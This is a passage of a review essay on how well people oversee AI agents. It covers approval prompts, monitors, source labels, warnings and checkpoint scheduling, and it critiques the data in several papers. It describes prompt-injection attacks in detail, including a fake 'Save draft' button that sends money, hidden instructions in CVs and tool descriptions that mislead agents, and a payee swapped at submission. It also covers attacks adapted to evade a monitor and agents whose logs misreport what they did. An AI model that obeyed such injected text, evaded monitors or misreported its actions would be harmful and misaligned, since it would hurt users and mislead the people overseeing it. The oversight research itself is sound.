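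In a test without participants, Hossain and colleagues ran the monitor on 120 cases in which an agent was about to break a restriction. It detected 107 of them (89.2%), reported that evidence was missing in 6 and wrongly passed 7. It detected 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones, the kind a preview most needs to explain. The cumulative rate fell to 75.0% against attacks adapted to evade the monitor and to 63.8% when part of the record was missing.

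The volunteers never encountered these failures, because the study gave them only correct previews. In real use, reviewers would not be shown the violations that the monitor misses. If people approved those actions as readily as harmless ones, 7 misses in every 120 violations would raise the ledger's unsafe approval rate from 24.2% to about 28%. The rate could rise further if people came to trust the preview and stopped checking the events behind it.

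The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs without blocking and in 6 and 7 with it, but with blocking each completed four fewer harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block the clear violations and a person should decide the cases where evidence is missing. Nobody has yet measured how well people decide those cases. Hossain and colleagues also want a study that shows reviewers deliberately wrong previews, to see whether anyone notices.

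### A better display can make people more confident in mistakes

An earlier paper suggests why wrong previews should be tested. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI gives of its steps. They ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. They found it tiring to read and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed the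 log, though the cart contained two. Four people also wanted to be able to do more than accept or reject at an approval prompt. In the invoice case, for example, the user wants the agent to send a different file but cannot tell it so by pressing Deny.

The second study tested three shorter summaries, using answers the agent had already produced. People correctly judged 39.1% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52.2% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65.2% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so some of this difference may be due to task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart gives that impression because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

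The final study combined the checklist with the full record, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s |
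| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 270.8 s | 229.6 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display helped people find errors faster and raised their confidence, but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. The new display therefore did not reduce how often people accepted wrong answers, which is the closest thing in this study to an unsafe approval.

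The 41-second gain in finding errors is uncertain too, since its interval includes zero. The size of the rise in confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer is also uncertain, because its interval only just excludes zero and the result is based on 11 responses per display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the green ticks on the new display's checklist may have contributed to people's misplaced confidence. They prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants said they often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

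In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, confidence followed accuracy more closely with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The previews in this experiment came from recorded events and were always correct, whereas the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. That could explain the different results, although the studies differ in many other ways. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants judged finished answers rather than pending actions, faced no attacker, and could use the browser to redo the task themselves.

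How well informed people feel is poor evidence that a prompt works. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants' median rating of how well informed they felt was 5 out of 5 with Conleash and 4 with the ordinary prompt. Without refusal rates, those ratings cannot show that participants made better decisions.

### Source labels and prompts that an attacker can influence

No experiment among recent arXiv papers appears to have tested either source labels or task reminders alone on people. A source label might seem the most direct defence against an injected action. In the plumber example, it could warn that the instruction to forward a bank statement came from an email and not from the user.

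*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It addresses the risk that an attacker may control the words in the prompt. One of its test pages has a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers 5,000 to the attacker. If the browser bases the prompt on that label, a careful user who wanted to save a draft will approve the transfer. The paper's proposed card instead takes the recipient and amount from the form the browser is about to submit, and shows whether those details came from the user's instruction or from the page. The card appears in a part of the browser that the web page cannot alter.

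In tests by Irshad and colleagues, attacks succeeded 72% of the time with an ordinary confirmation and 0% of the time with the card. A programmed rule made the decisions in place of a user, and with the card it denied every action marked as an elevated risk. A person could overlook the warnings or grow tired of them, so the 0% shows only that the software caught the attacks. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a study with human participants.

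The design also includes a check that does not depend on the user's attention. In another attack, the page showed the right payee during approval, then swapped in the attacker's account as the browser submitted the form. The software compared the outgoing payment with the one the simulated user had approved and blocked the altered payment. Showing exact arguments protects users only if the action that runs is the one they saw, so a prompt needs this kind of check however well people read it.

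*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes tests that vary the layout of an approval card, with language models as the approvers. Such tests can help in designing an automated reviewer, but they can't replace studies of people. Software can also use labels without a person reading them. Some of the permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed label data so that software can stop private information from flowing to a public destination. They found that, in practice, users could often label their own request but not the outside data or tools.

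Harmless actions also use information from outside, which makes it hard for a person at a prompt to tell them from attacks. The harmless tasks in Irshad and colleagues' tests avoided this problem, because either nothing went to an outside recipient or the user had named the recipient. In the plumber example, however, the user never typed the plumber's address, and the agent found both it and the attacker's address in her inbox. A label reading "recipient taken from an email" would be true of both messages, and she would see it on many ordinary replies before it appeared on an attack. A label showing where the instruction came from would better distinguish attacks from ordinary replies, but the software would have to work out which sentence had led the model to propose the action.

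## Whether people notice a misled agent while they work on a task

A misled agent can do harm without triggering an approval prompt, which would alert the user that she has a decision to make. It may recommend the wrong job candidate, quote a false price or draft a letter with something odd in it, and the user is protected only if she notices the problem while thinking about her own task. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 recreated this situation by giving participants a goal, such as booking a trip or buying a product, without telling them that the agent or website would try to mislead them.

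These studies measured whether people noticed something wrong or avoided harm, not what they approved. People can do either without the other. A shopper who never hurries may ignore a false countdown without recognising it as manipulation. Another may notice that a website has ticked a box for her but leave it ticked because she wants to finish.

### Nine agents set up to mislead their users

Li and colleagues built a test platform called HAT-Lab with nine working agents, each rigged to mislead its user. Five read a prompt injection. One of these ranks job candidates, and hidden text in a CV leads it to inflate that candidate's qualifications. Another scores a depression questionnaire and reports a dangerously high score for a patient who is not severely depressed. Three other agents have a corrupted memory. One of them books a medical appointment and then a flight, and tells the airline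 about the user's recent heart surgery. The last agent compares ride fares and adds $10 to one company's price because the description of a rival's booking tool contains an instruction to do so.

Some of these attacks are much easier to spot than others. Anyone who reads the cover letters one agent writes in English can see that it spells "University" as "Universität". The email agent's attack is harder to spot because the agent sends personal information to an attacker, then deletes both the attacker's message and its own reply.

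The 303 participants came from Prolific, an online research service, and most used language models often. Each received a role and an objective for three of the nine tasks and had 20 to 25 minutes to complete them. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Li and colleagues counted "yes" or "unsure" as noticing, and separately counted how often people could also describe the attack correctly.

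### A notice, a reminder and an alert

Every participant saw one of three warnings. The first was a notice that appeared once, at the start. The second was a small icon beside each of the agent's responses, with a general reminder that agents can be risky. The third was an alert that interrupted users when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing.

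| Warning | People | Noticed something | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

Li and colleagues published the percentages and the numbers of people, but not the counts in brackets. Those counts assume that each person completed three tasks, which fits every percentage in the table. Most of the percentages cannot be shares of people. For example, no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%.

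The first result, 8.6%, is probably the share of tasks done with the one-time notice in which people noticed something, although Li and colleagues describe it as the share of participants who noticed an attack. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 people (28.1%) noticed something in at least one task. That is still a poor result, but a user who becomes suspicious once in three tasks may be more careful in the next one.

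The one-time notice hardly worked as a warning, since only 24% of that group noticed it. Every group received a warning, so there is no baseline for measuring whether or how much the notice helped. The persistent reminder and the alert both did better than the notice, but the 5-point difference between those two amounts to nine tasks and could easily be due to chance.

The alert might work less well in a real product, because every task in the study contained an attack, so an alert about a suspicious output was nearly always right. Real software would have to detect the attack first, and would sometimes interrupt people over harmless outputs. If people learned that most alerts were false, they would probably take them less seriously.

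### Noticing something and knowing what it is

With the one-time notice, people correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of tasks (about 15 of 549). With the alert, the rate seems to have been 17.2% (about 31 of 180). Li and colleagues call both figures perception rates in one passage, but they report perception rates of 8.6% and 25.0% for these groups, and elsewhere they give 2.7% as the rate of correct identification.

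If that reading is right, people who noticed something could explain it about a third of the time with the notice and about two-thirds of the time with the alert. The alert interrupted people when the suspicious output appeared, which may have shown them where to look.

Neither rate directly measures protection. The identification rate can be too strict, because a traveller who thinks a fare looks too high and checks it elsewhere is safe even if she has no idea that someone tampered with a tool description. The noticing rate is generous, because it counts "unsure" answers and the person may have been reacting to something unrelated, such as clumsy writing. No task had an honest agent, so a participant who found every output questionable would have scored 100%.

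The questionnaire may also have raised the noticing rate. In the published example, people first say whether the cover letters seemed unusual. Two questions later, they learn that one letter contained manipulated content and rate how serious that is. If the questions about the other tasks followed the same order, people already knew that their first task had contained an attack when they answered about their second and third.

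The order of the questions also weakens another of the paper's findings. Participants rated the attack on the depression questionnaire as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people know which tasks are risky but fail to act on that knowledge. However, participants seem to have given these ratings just after learning about the attack. The ratings show that people cared about the attack once they knew about it, but don't show that they had the danger in mind while working.

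### When checking is easy

The alert's effect varied a lot between tasks. People noticed the cover-letter attack 6.3% of the time with the one-time notice and 40% with the alert. For an agent that invented citations after reading instructions on a web page to switch off its search tool, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose much less for the false ride fare, from 7.9% to 15%, and for the email agent, from 9.3% to 15%.

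Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. A strange spelling is visible on the screen and a citation takes a moment to look up, but checking a fare means opening another service. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, an alert should include the evidence a person needs to judge it. But only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15% is about three people and 40% about eight. Li and colleagues also arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and did not vary the effort of checking within a task.

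Warnings seem to have reassured some people. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often reported that their trust in AI had increased. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Such users treat the warning as proof that the system is protecting them. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study gave a similar false reassurance.

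### Two sets of group sizes

The paper reports inconsistent numbers for how many people saw each warning. Random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 according to the description of the method, but the results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303.

The group sizes in the results table (183, 60 and 60) fit the other numbers better. They produce the overall noticing rate of 14.1% that Li and colleagues report, while groups of 101, 103 and 99 would produce about 17.8%. With three tasks per person, 103 people also could not produce a rate of exactly 20.0%, and 99 people could not produce a rate of exactly 25.0%.

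Giving everyone an equal chance of seeing each warning would almost never produce a split of 183, 60 and 60. If the larger group formed in some other way, the discrepancy is more than a typing error. For instance, Li and colleagues may have recruited many of the 183 at a different time, and those people may have differed from the rest in attentiveness or experience. The gap between 8.6% and 25.0% is too large to be luck, but we can't tell how much of it the alert caused without knowing how the groups formed.

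### Technical experts

IT professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants with all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's output and assume that the agent works properly.

The evidence for this is weak. Of the 119 IT professionals, 69 got the notice, 29 the reminder and 21 the alert. If those 21 people had noticed an attack in three more of their 63 tasks, they would have matched everyone else. In a standard test that combines the three groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats one person's three tasks as if three different people had done them.

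In one of the two coding tasks, an agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. In the other, hidden text in a job applicant's code misled an agent that was assessing it, and 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed. Li and colleagues don't say how many people these percentages are based on. The smallest groups that could produce them are 11 experts and 37 others, in which case 9.1% would be one person and 8.1% would be three. These tasks also tested whether people noticed a misled agent, which is a different skill from finding defects in code that an agent has written.

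Experts and others may also have done different mixes of tasks, since Li and colleagues reserved the set containing the medical and coding tasks for people with relevant backgrounds. The results therefore do not establish that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks, though they give reason to doubt that it makes them much better.

People's confidence in their ability to spot problems also didn't predict whether they noticed attacks. With the one-time notice, people with high confidence noticed attacks in 8.0% of tasks and people with low confidence in 8.9%. People who reported little trust in the agent during a task noticed far more often, 23.2% of the time compared with 7.0%. But they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something wrong may have caused the low trust.

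### People miss manipulations when they work alone

These failures may have little to do with agents, since an early experiment suggests that people also overlook harmful requests when they fill in a web form themselves. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied privacy attacks on agents that use websites by clicking and typing on the screen, as a person would. They took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, including airlines, health services and government offices, and made six doctored versions of each, 234 pages in all. For comparison, 39 people each did six of the tasks without an agent, each with a different kind of attack.

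The participants played a fictional person and had a list of that person's details, from name and address to credit score and health insurance number. Chen and colleagues told them to avoid privacy violations, which should have made them more cautious than usual. Yet 29 of the 39 typed sensitive information into a field irrelevant to the task, such as a credit score field when booking a flight. In another attack, a pop-up privacy policy falsely justified collecting such information. Thirty-eight people accepted the policy, and 35 then entered the information. Fifteen followed a phishing link and entered private details on the linked page.

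The results for two other attacks are uncertain because the paper gives different figures in its table and its text. One attack switched on a paid membership in advance, so that people had to switch it off. It succeeded with 76.9% of people according to the table, but 35.9% according to the text. The other used emotional language to persuade people to switch the membership on themselves, and its success rate was 69.2% in the table and 66.7% in the text. The first discrepancy affects Chen and colleagues' argument that people are more sceptical than agents of settings chosen for them. The argument holds at 35.9%, but at 76.9% people did slightly worse than OpenAI's Operator agent, which fell for this attack 74.4% of the time.

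The participants also had less reason than usual to protect the data, because it belonged to a fictional person. To enter the study, they had to pass a test in which they typed that person's airline booking number into a form. Some may have concluded that their job was to fill in every field on the page.

Chen and colleagues conclude that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because nobody in it oversaw an agent. A person who sees nothing wrong with a flight booking form that asks for her credit score may well approve an agent's proposal to fill it in. But she might look more critically at an agent's work than at her own.

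### Overseeing a recorded agent

A few months later, several of the same researchers tested oversight in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 22 participants did eight of 16 tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight, in varying order. The tasks took place on imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one manipulative design, a feature that steers users into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers did not mention these designs beforehand.

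Participants oversaw Operator by watching a video of it doing the task, with its written plan beside the video. They could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approving the agent's actions, and skipping the task counted as disagreeing.

Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when overseeing the agent than when working alone. Their table shows an improvement in only 10. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and in the remaining two, a smaller share avoided it when overseeing. The project page for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* repeats the table without a correction.

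With 10 to 12 people for each design in each condition, one person changes a rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. One of the two declines and two of the 10 improvements are differences of a single person. The total is more informative. People avoided the manipulation in 127 of 176 tasks when working alone (72.2%) and in 148 of 176 when overseeing an agent (84.1%), with the counts calculated from the percentages.

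But part of that gain may come from the agent rather than the people overseeing it. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it did best in an earlier test without human participants, where it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table below separates the two kinds of task, with the number of people calculated from the published percentages.

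| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad default (a data-sharing box already ticked) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 8 of 10 (80.0%) |
| Trick question (confusing wording) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 3 of 12 (25.0%) | 5 of 10 (50.0%) |
| Forced registration (an optional account that seems compulsory) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) | 3 of 12 (25.0%) |
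| Hidden information (relevant details disguised) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) | 4 of 12 (33.3%) |
| All five, where Operator had stopped to ask | 18 of 55 (32.7%) | 29 of 55 (52.7%) |
| The other 11, which Operator had avoided | 109 of 121 (90.1%) | 119 of 121 (98.3%) |

Of the 21 extra tasks in which people avoided the manipulation, 10 involved designs that Operator had avoided by itself. If Operator behaved the same way in the videos, an overseer could have got those right by doing nothing. The five designs that had made Operator stop are a better test of human judgement. People improved on them, but still fell for the manipulation in 26 of 55 tasks.

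### Why people avoided more and noticed less

People often skipped a task when the agent did something they didn't expect, such as moving on without scrolling through the terms and conditions. They hadn't read the terms either, but recognising that the agent was being careless was enough to protect them from anything harmful there.

The experiment could not measure the downside of this kind of caution, because every site contained a manipulative design and stopping was never a false alarm. On a site without one, a person who stops the agent whenever it skips the small print would lose a purchase she wanted and gain nothing. The avoidance rate therefore resembles an unsafe approval rate without a legitimate approval rate.

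People were also slightly more likely to say they had not noticed a manipulation when they oversaw the agent (66% of answers) than when they worked alone (59%). The difference is about 12 answers out of 176 and could be chance, but people also rated the designs as less deceptive when they oversaw the agent. The interviews suggest this was because participants followed what the agent was doing and stopped looking at the rest of the page. Four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

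Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling and treat it as a risk of oversight. It isn't always harmful. If a page carries a false claim that a product is about to sell out and the agent picks a different one, the person overseeing the agent loses nothing by missing the claim. The harm is clearer when that person would have chosen differently. One participant accepted the trash bags the agent picked, then went back to the website, thought they might be too small and said she would not have chosen them. An approval prompt for that purchase could have shown the exact product and price without showing that the page had a better option.

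Trying to work out what the agent was doing also left people with less attention for the website. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missed an action because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

Habit also mattered, with or without an agent. Several people who accepted a forced registration considered it normal because so many websites require an account. Forced registration was one of the two designs on which people did worse when overseeing an agent. An agent that stops to ask about creating an account does little to help someone who sees nothing unusual in the request.

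### What a recorded agent leaves out

Showing everyone the same recording let Tang and colleagues avoid long waits and differences between runs, but participants who disagreed with the agent could only skip the task. With a live agent, they could have unticked a box themselves, told it to choose another product or taken over for one step. Some people who skipped might have preferred to correct the mistake and carry on, while others may have let a small problem pass rather than abandon the whole task.

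The video also kept playing unless the participant intervened, whereas a live agent that asks for approval waits for an answer. A participant who wasn't paying attention therefore counted as approving the action. Before consequential steps such as placing an order, participants almost always checked what the agent had done and then confirmed it, so an explicit request did get their attention.

In other respects, the study probably made people more attentive than they would be in ordinary use. They spent about an hour on a video call with a researcher and had nothing else to do while the agent worked, whereas many people use an agent so that they can do something else. The experiment cannot show how often such users would be looking at the screen when the agent reached a ticked box or a misleading offer.

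## Approving plans and choosing how often to ask

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone can step in only if it alerts them, so its designers must decide when it should. The agent can show its plan before starting, ask before each action, pause at a few checkpoints or present the finished work. Many people already combine these approaches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, watch it as it works and review the result.

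The timing of an approval request determines what the user can see and what she can still prevent. The table shows this for the plumber example, in which an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward a bank statement to an attacker.

| Moment | What the user judges | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A plan to find the invoice and send a reply | Mistakes in the plan itself |
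| Before each action | Each email, just before the agent sends it | Either email |
| At chosen checkpoints | Everything the agent has done since the last check | Later actions, plus earlier ones that the agent can undo |
| At the end | The finished task, with both emails sent | Nothing that has already left her account |

A plan gives her little protection here, because the agent writes it before reading the email that contains the attack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan also cannot catch ordinary mistakes in the details of a later action, such as a wrong recipient. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the paper calls the request a notification, not a form of control.

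*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats plan previews, confirmation of individual steps and the ability to interrupt as separate safeguards. It recommends that designers decide explicitly which safeguards apply to payments, deletions, passwords and messages to outsiders.

### Plans and problematic actions

One experiment, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared strategies of this kind directly. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user.

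The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not improve as much at correcting such actions once they were visible. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they could correct them.

A plan can still reduce harm in that case. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts something harmful in 40 of 100 tasks and users stop a quarter of the attempts, so 30 succeed. If a plan halves the attempts to 20 and users still stop a quarter, 15 succeed. A study should therefore report both how often problems arise and how often people correct them.

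A plan could reduce problematic actions in at least two ways. Users might read it and remove bad steps, or an agent with a written plan might stray from the task less often. The second effect would occur even if nobody read the plan, so it would not be evidence about human judgement. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the agent always write a plan but showing it to only half the users.

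The weaker result for correction is also hard to interpret. If a plan removes the obvious problems, the rest may be harder to spot, so people could correct a smaller share of them even if they are just as attentive. Approval rates among Yan's participants who set standing rules are similarly hard to interpret, because the rules changed which actions those participants saw.

Interviews with the participants suggest that, besides having the controls, people had to recognise while the agent was working when a decision was needed. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement is not enough unless the system points out those moments early enough for people to act. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

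People at least seem to read plans. In usage data from Claude Code, users rejected 39% of plans, though they may have done so because they wanted a different approach, not because the plans were unsafe.

### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how many checkpoints a task should have and where to put them. They first watched eight people use three real agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, copying invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of their first task and only the final result of the other four.

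Most people first checked whether the final screen looked right. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that step onwards.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had wasted its time on something far from what they wanted, when an earlier pause could have cleared up the misunderstanding. Checking every step also had little appeal, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." ChatGPT's agent let people take over at any time, but six said this left them unsure when to look.

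Participants also failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake, for example by choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

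The agents' most common fault was reporting something different from what they did. In one travel task, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. This is a problem for any method that asks people to approve an agent's description of its next step, because here the description would have shown the right date.

### Calculating the cheapest schedule

Zhou and colleagues modelled this routine and used the model to choose checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. Unlike an approval prompt, a checkpoint comes after the agent has taken the steps under review.

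Suppose that a task has *N* steps and that the user has just verified everything up to step *i*. The model considers each later step *j* as the place for the next check. It writes *T*(*i*, *j*) for the expected time to finish the task if the next check comes after step *j*, and the smallest of these values can be called *V*(*i*). Then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

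where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols have these meanings:

- *C* is the time the user takes to confirm whether the work looks right at step *j*.
- *P* is the probability that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are correct, which is the product of their success probabilities.
- *F*(*m*) is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*. For this to happen, the steps between *i* and *m* must succeed and step *m* must fail.
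- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps one by one from *i* + 1 until she reaches the mistake.
- *K* is the time to tell the agent how to fix it.
- *R*(*m*) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.

In this equation, the user always spends time on the check. If the work is right, she continues from step *j*. If it is wrong, she also spends time finding the mistake, correcting it and waiting for the agent to redo the work, and then continues from the last correct step, *m* − 1. The equation omits the agent's first run through the steps because it takes the same time whatever the schedule.

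A longer gap between checks therefore saves confirmation time but increases the time lost to a mistake. To find the best balance, the software starts at the end of the task, where *V*(*N*) is zero because no steps remain. It works out the best choice after step *N* − 1, uses that to work out the best choice after step *N* − 2, and so on back to the start. It can leave out *K* because the user has to correct every mistake wherever the checks are.

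### A task with five steps

The paper illustrates the method with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Multiplying these gives the agent about a 32% chance of getting all five right. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time.

After step 4, the only choice is to check after step 5. The check costs 1 unit. There is a 15% chance of a mistake, which costs 1 unit to inspect and 1 to redo, and then the user is back at step 4:

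*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + *V*(4)], so *V*(4) = 1.53.

After step 3, the user could check after step 4 or wait until step 5. If she checks after step 4, and does the same again whenever she finds a mistake there, the expected time is

*T*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + *T*(3, 4)], so *T*(3, 4) = 3.06.

If she waits, the first mistake could be at step 4 (15%) or step 5 (0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%). A mistake at step 4 takes 1 unit to find and 2 to redo, while a mistake at step 5 takes 2 to find and 1 to redo:

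*T*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 2 + *T*(3, 5)] + 0.1275 × [2 + 1 + 1.53], so *T*(3, 5) = 2.39.

Waiting is the better option once the user has verified step 3, so the next check should come at the end. The paper's schedule also puts that check at the end. If she has verified only step 1 or step 2, the schedule has her check again after the next step.

The published equation does not produce that earlier part of the schedule. Once the user has verified step 2, checking after step 3 takes 3.72 units and waiting until step 5 takes 3.22. The best schedule for the whole task therefore has two checks, one after step 2 and one at the end. Zhou and colleagues may have used slightly different values or code for the printed example. Solving the equation for three complete schedules gives the following times.

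| Schedule | Expected time, excluding the agent's first run |
|---|---|
| Check only at the end | 9.7 units |
| Check after every step | 9.0 units |
| Check after step 2 and at the end | 7.5 units |

The discrepancy doesn't change the general point that a few checks can be cheaper than either extreme.

The right number of checks depends strongly on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of success. At 99%, it scheduled only one check, at the end. When a few error-prone steps were clustered in the middle of a task, the model scheduled more closely spaced checks there.

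### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community and paid each $5 for about 15 minutes. Every participant used both methods on three tasks (filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing Overcooked). The agent was simulated, with fixed timings, so that neither method could benefit from a lucky run. At each check, participants could click through the agent's steps and mark the first wrong one. Every run used in the comparison contained an error, so each participant also did one error-free run to keep them from assuming there was always a mistake.

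| | Check only at the end | Model's checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 264.7 s | 228.9 s | 13.5% |
| Shopping | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |

Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because people had already spent time confirming correct steps.

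In ordinary use, the average saving could be larger or smaller. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. However, the first error in a run is more likely to come early, where checkpoints helped most. A real agent may also make several errors in one run.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether the exact placement of the checks matters, because no group used a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than a similar number of randomly placed checks, so most of the gain may come from choosing a sensible number.

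Much of the time saved was time spent waiting. On average, the agent's work took up 78% of a run, while confirming took 13% and diagnosing 9%. The model's checkpoints reduced the redoing of steps by 22%. Shorter waits matter to someone who sits watching the agent, as the participants did. A user who is doing something else may not mind waiting an extra minute but may well mind being called back three times. The model gives equal weight to a second of waiting and a second of attention.

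Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. One explained that with a check only at the end, "I don't know which step to check." Participants wanted more frequent checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, than for buying groceries. However, the shopping agent often failed, so the model scheduled frequent checks for a task that many participants considered trivial.

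In the survey, 81% agreed that checkpoints reduced errors and 83% that they helped prevent harmful ones, but these are opinions. In the test, people finished sooner with checkpoints. The published results do not include how many errors people found with each method, so they don't show whether people also missed fewer mistakes with checkpoints.

Testing whether people detect errors requires a different design. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives people six programming tasks to do with an agent. Two contain no defect, two contain a silent defect, and two contain a blatant one. The study records how confident participants are, how they check the work, and whether they find and fix the defect. A similar test of checkpoints could show whether frequent checks help people find errors or just make them feel more careful.

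### Why a fast schedule may not be a safe one

The model assumes that a check always works. Once the user confirms a step, that step and all the earlier ones count as correct, and she never has to look at them again. The eight people in the first study did not always check correctly, and neither did the people who judged finished answers for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Overlooking an error could be especially harmful with checkpoints. Suppose an agent selects the wrong dates in step 3 and the user confirms the work after step 4. If she notices at the end that the hotel is wrong, she would start looking at step 5 under the model's routine, and would miss the error unless she went further back.

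The model also does not account for attackers. Its success probabilities describe ordinary mistakes and can be estimated from an agent's usual performance, but a prompt injection may occur at a step that has worked many times before, such as opening an email. The model schedules fewer checks for more reliable agents, however much damage an injected action could do. An attacker who knew the schedule could also try to place the harmful action just after a check.

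Finally, Zhou and colleagues measure a mistake only by the time it takes to find it and redo the work. That suits a shopping cart, where the user can replace a wrong item, but she cannot unsend a bank statement. They recognise this problem and suggest including other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. To prevent irreversible harm, the check would have to come before the action.

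If the penalty for harm were high enough, a model of this kind would favor many more checks. How often to ask would then depend on how well people keep checking as requests increase, which Zhou and colleagues leave out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and in that model, referring too many actions to a person can make the system less safe.

### When people step in without a prompt

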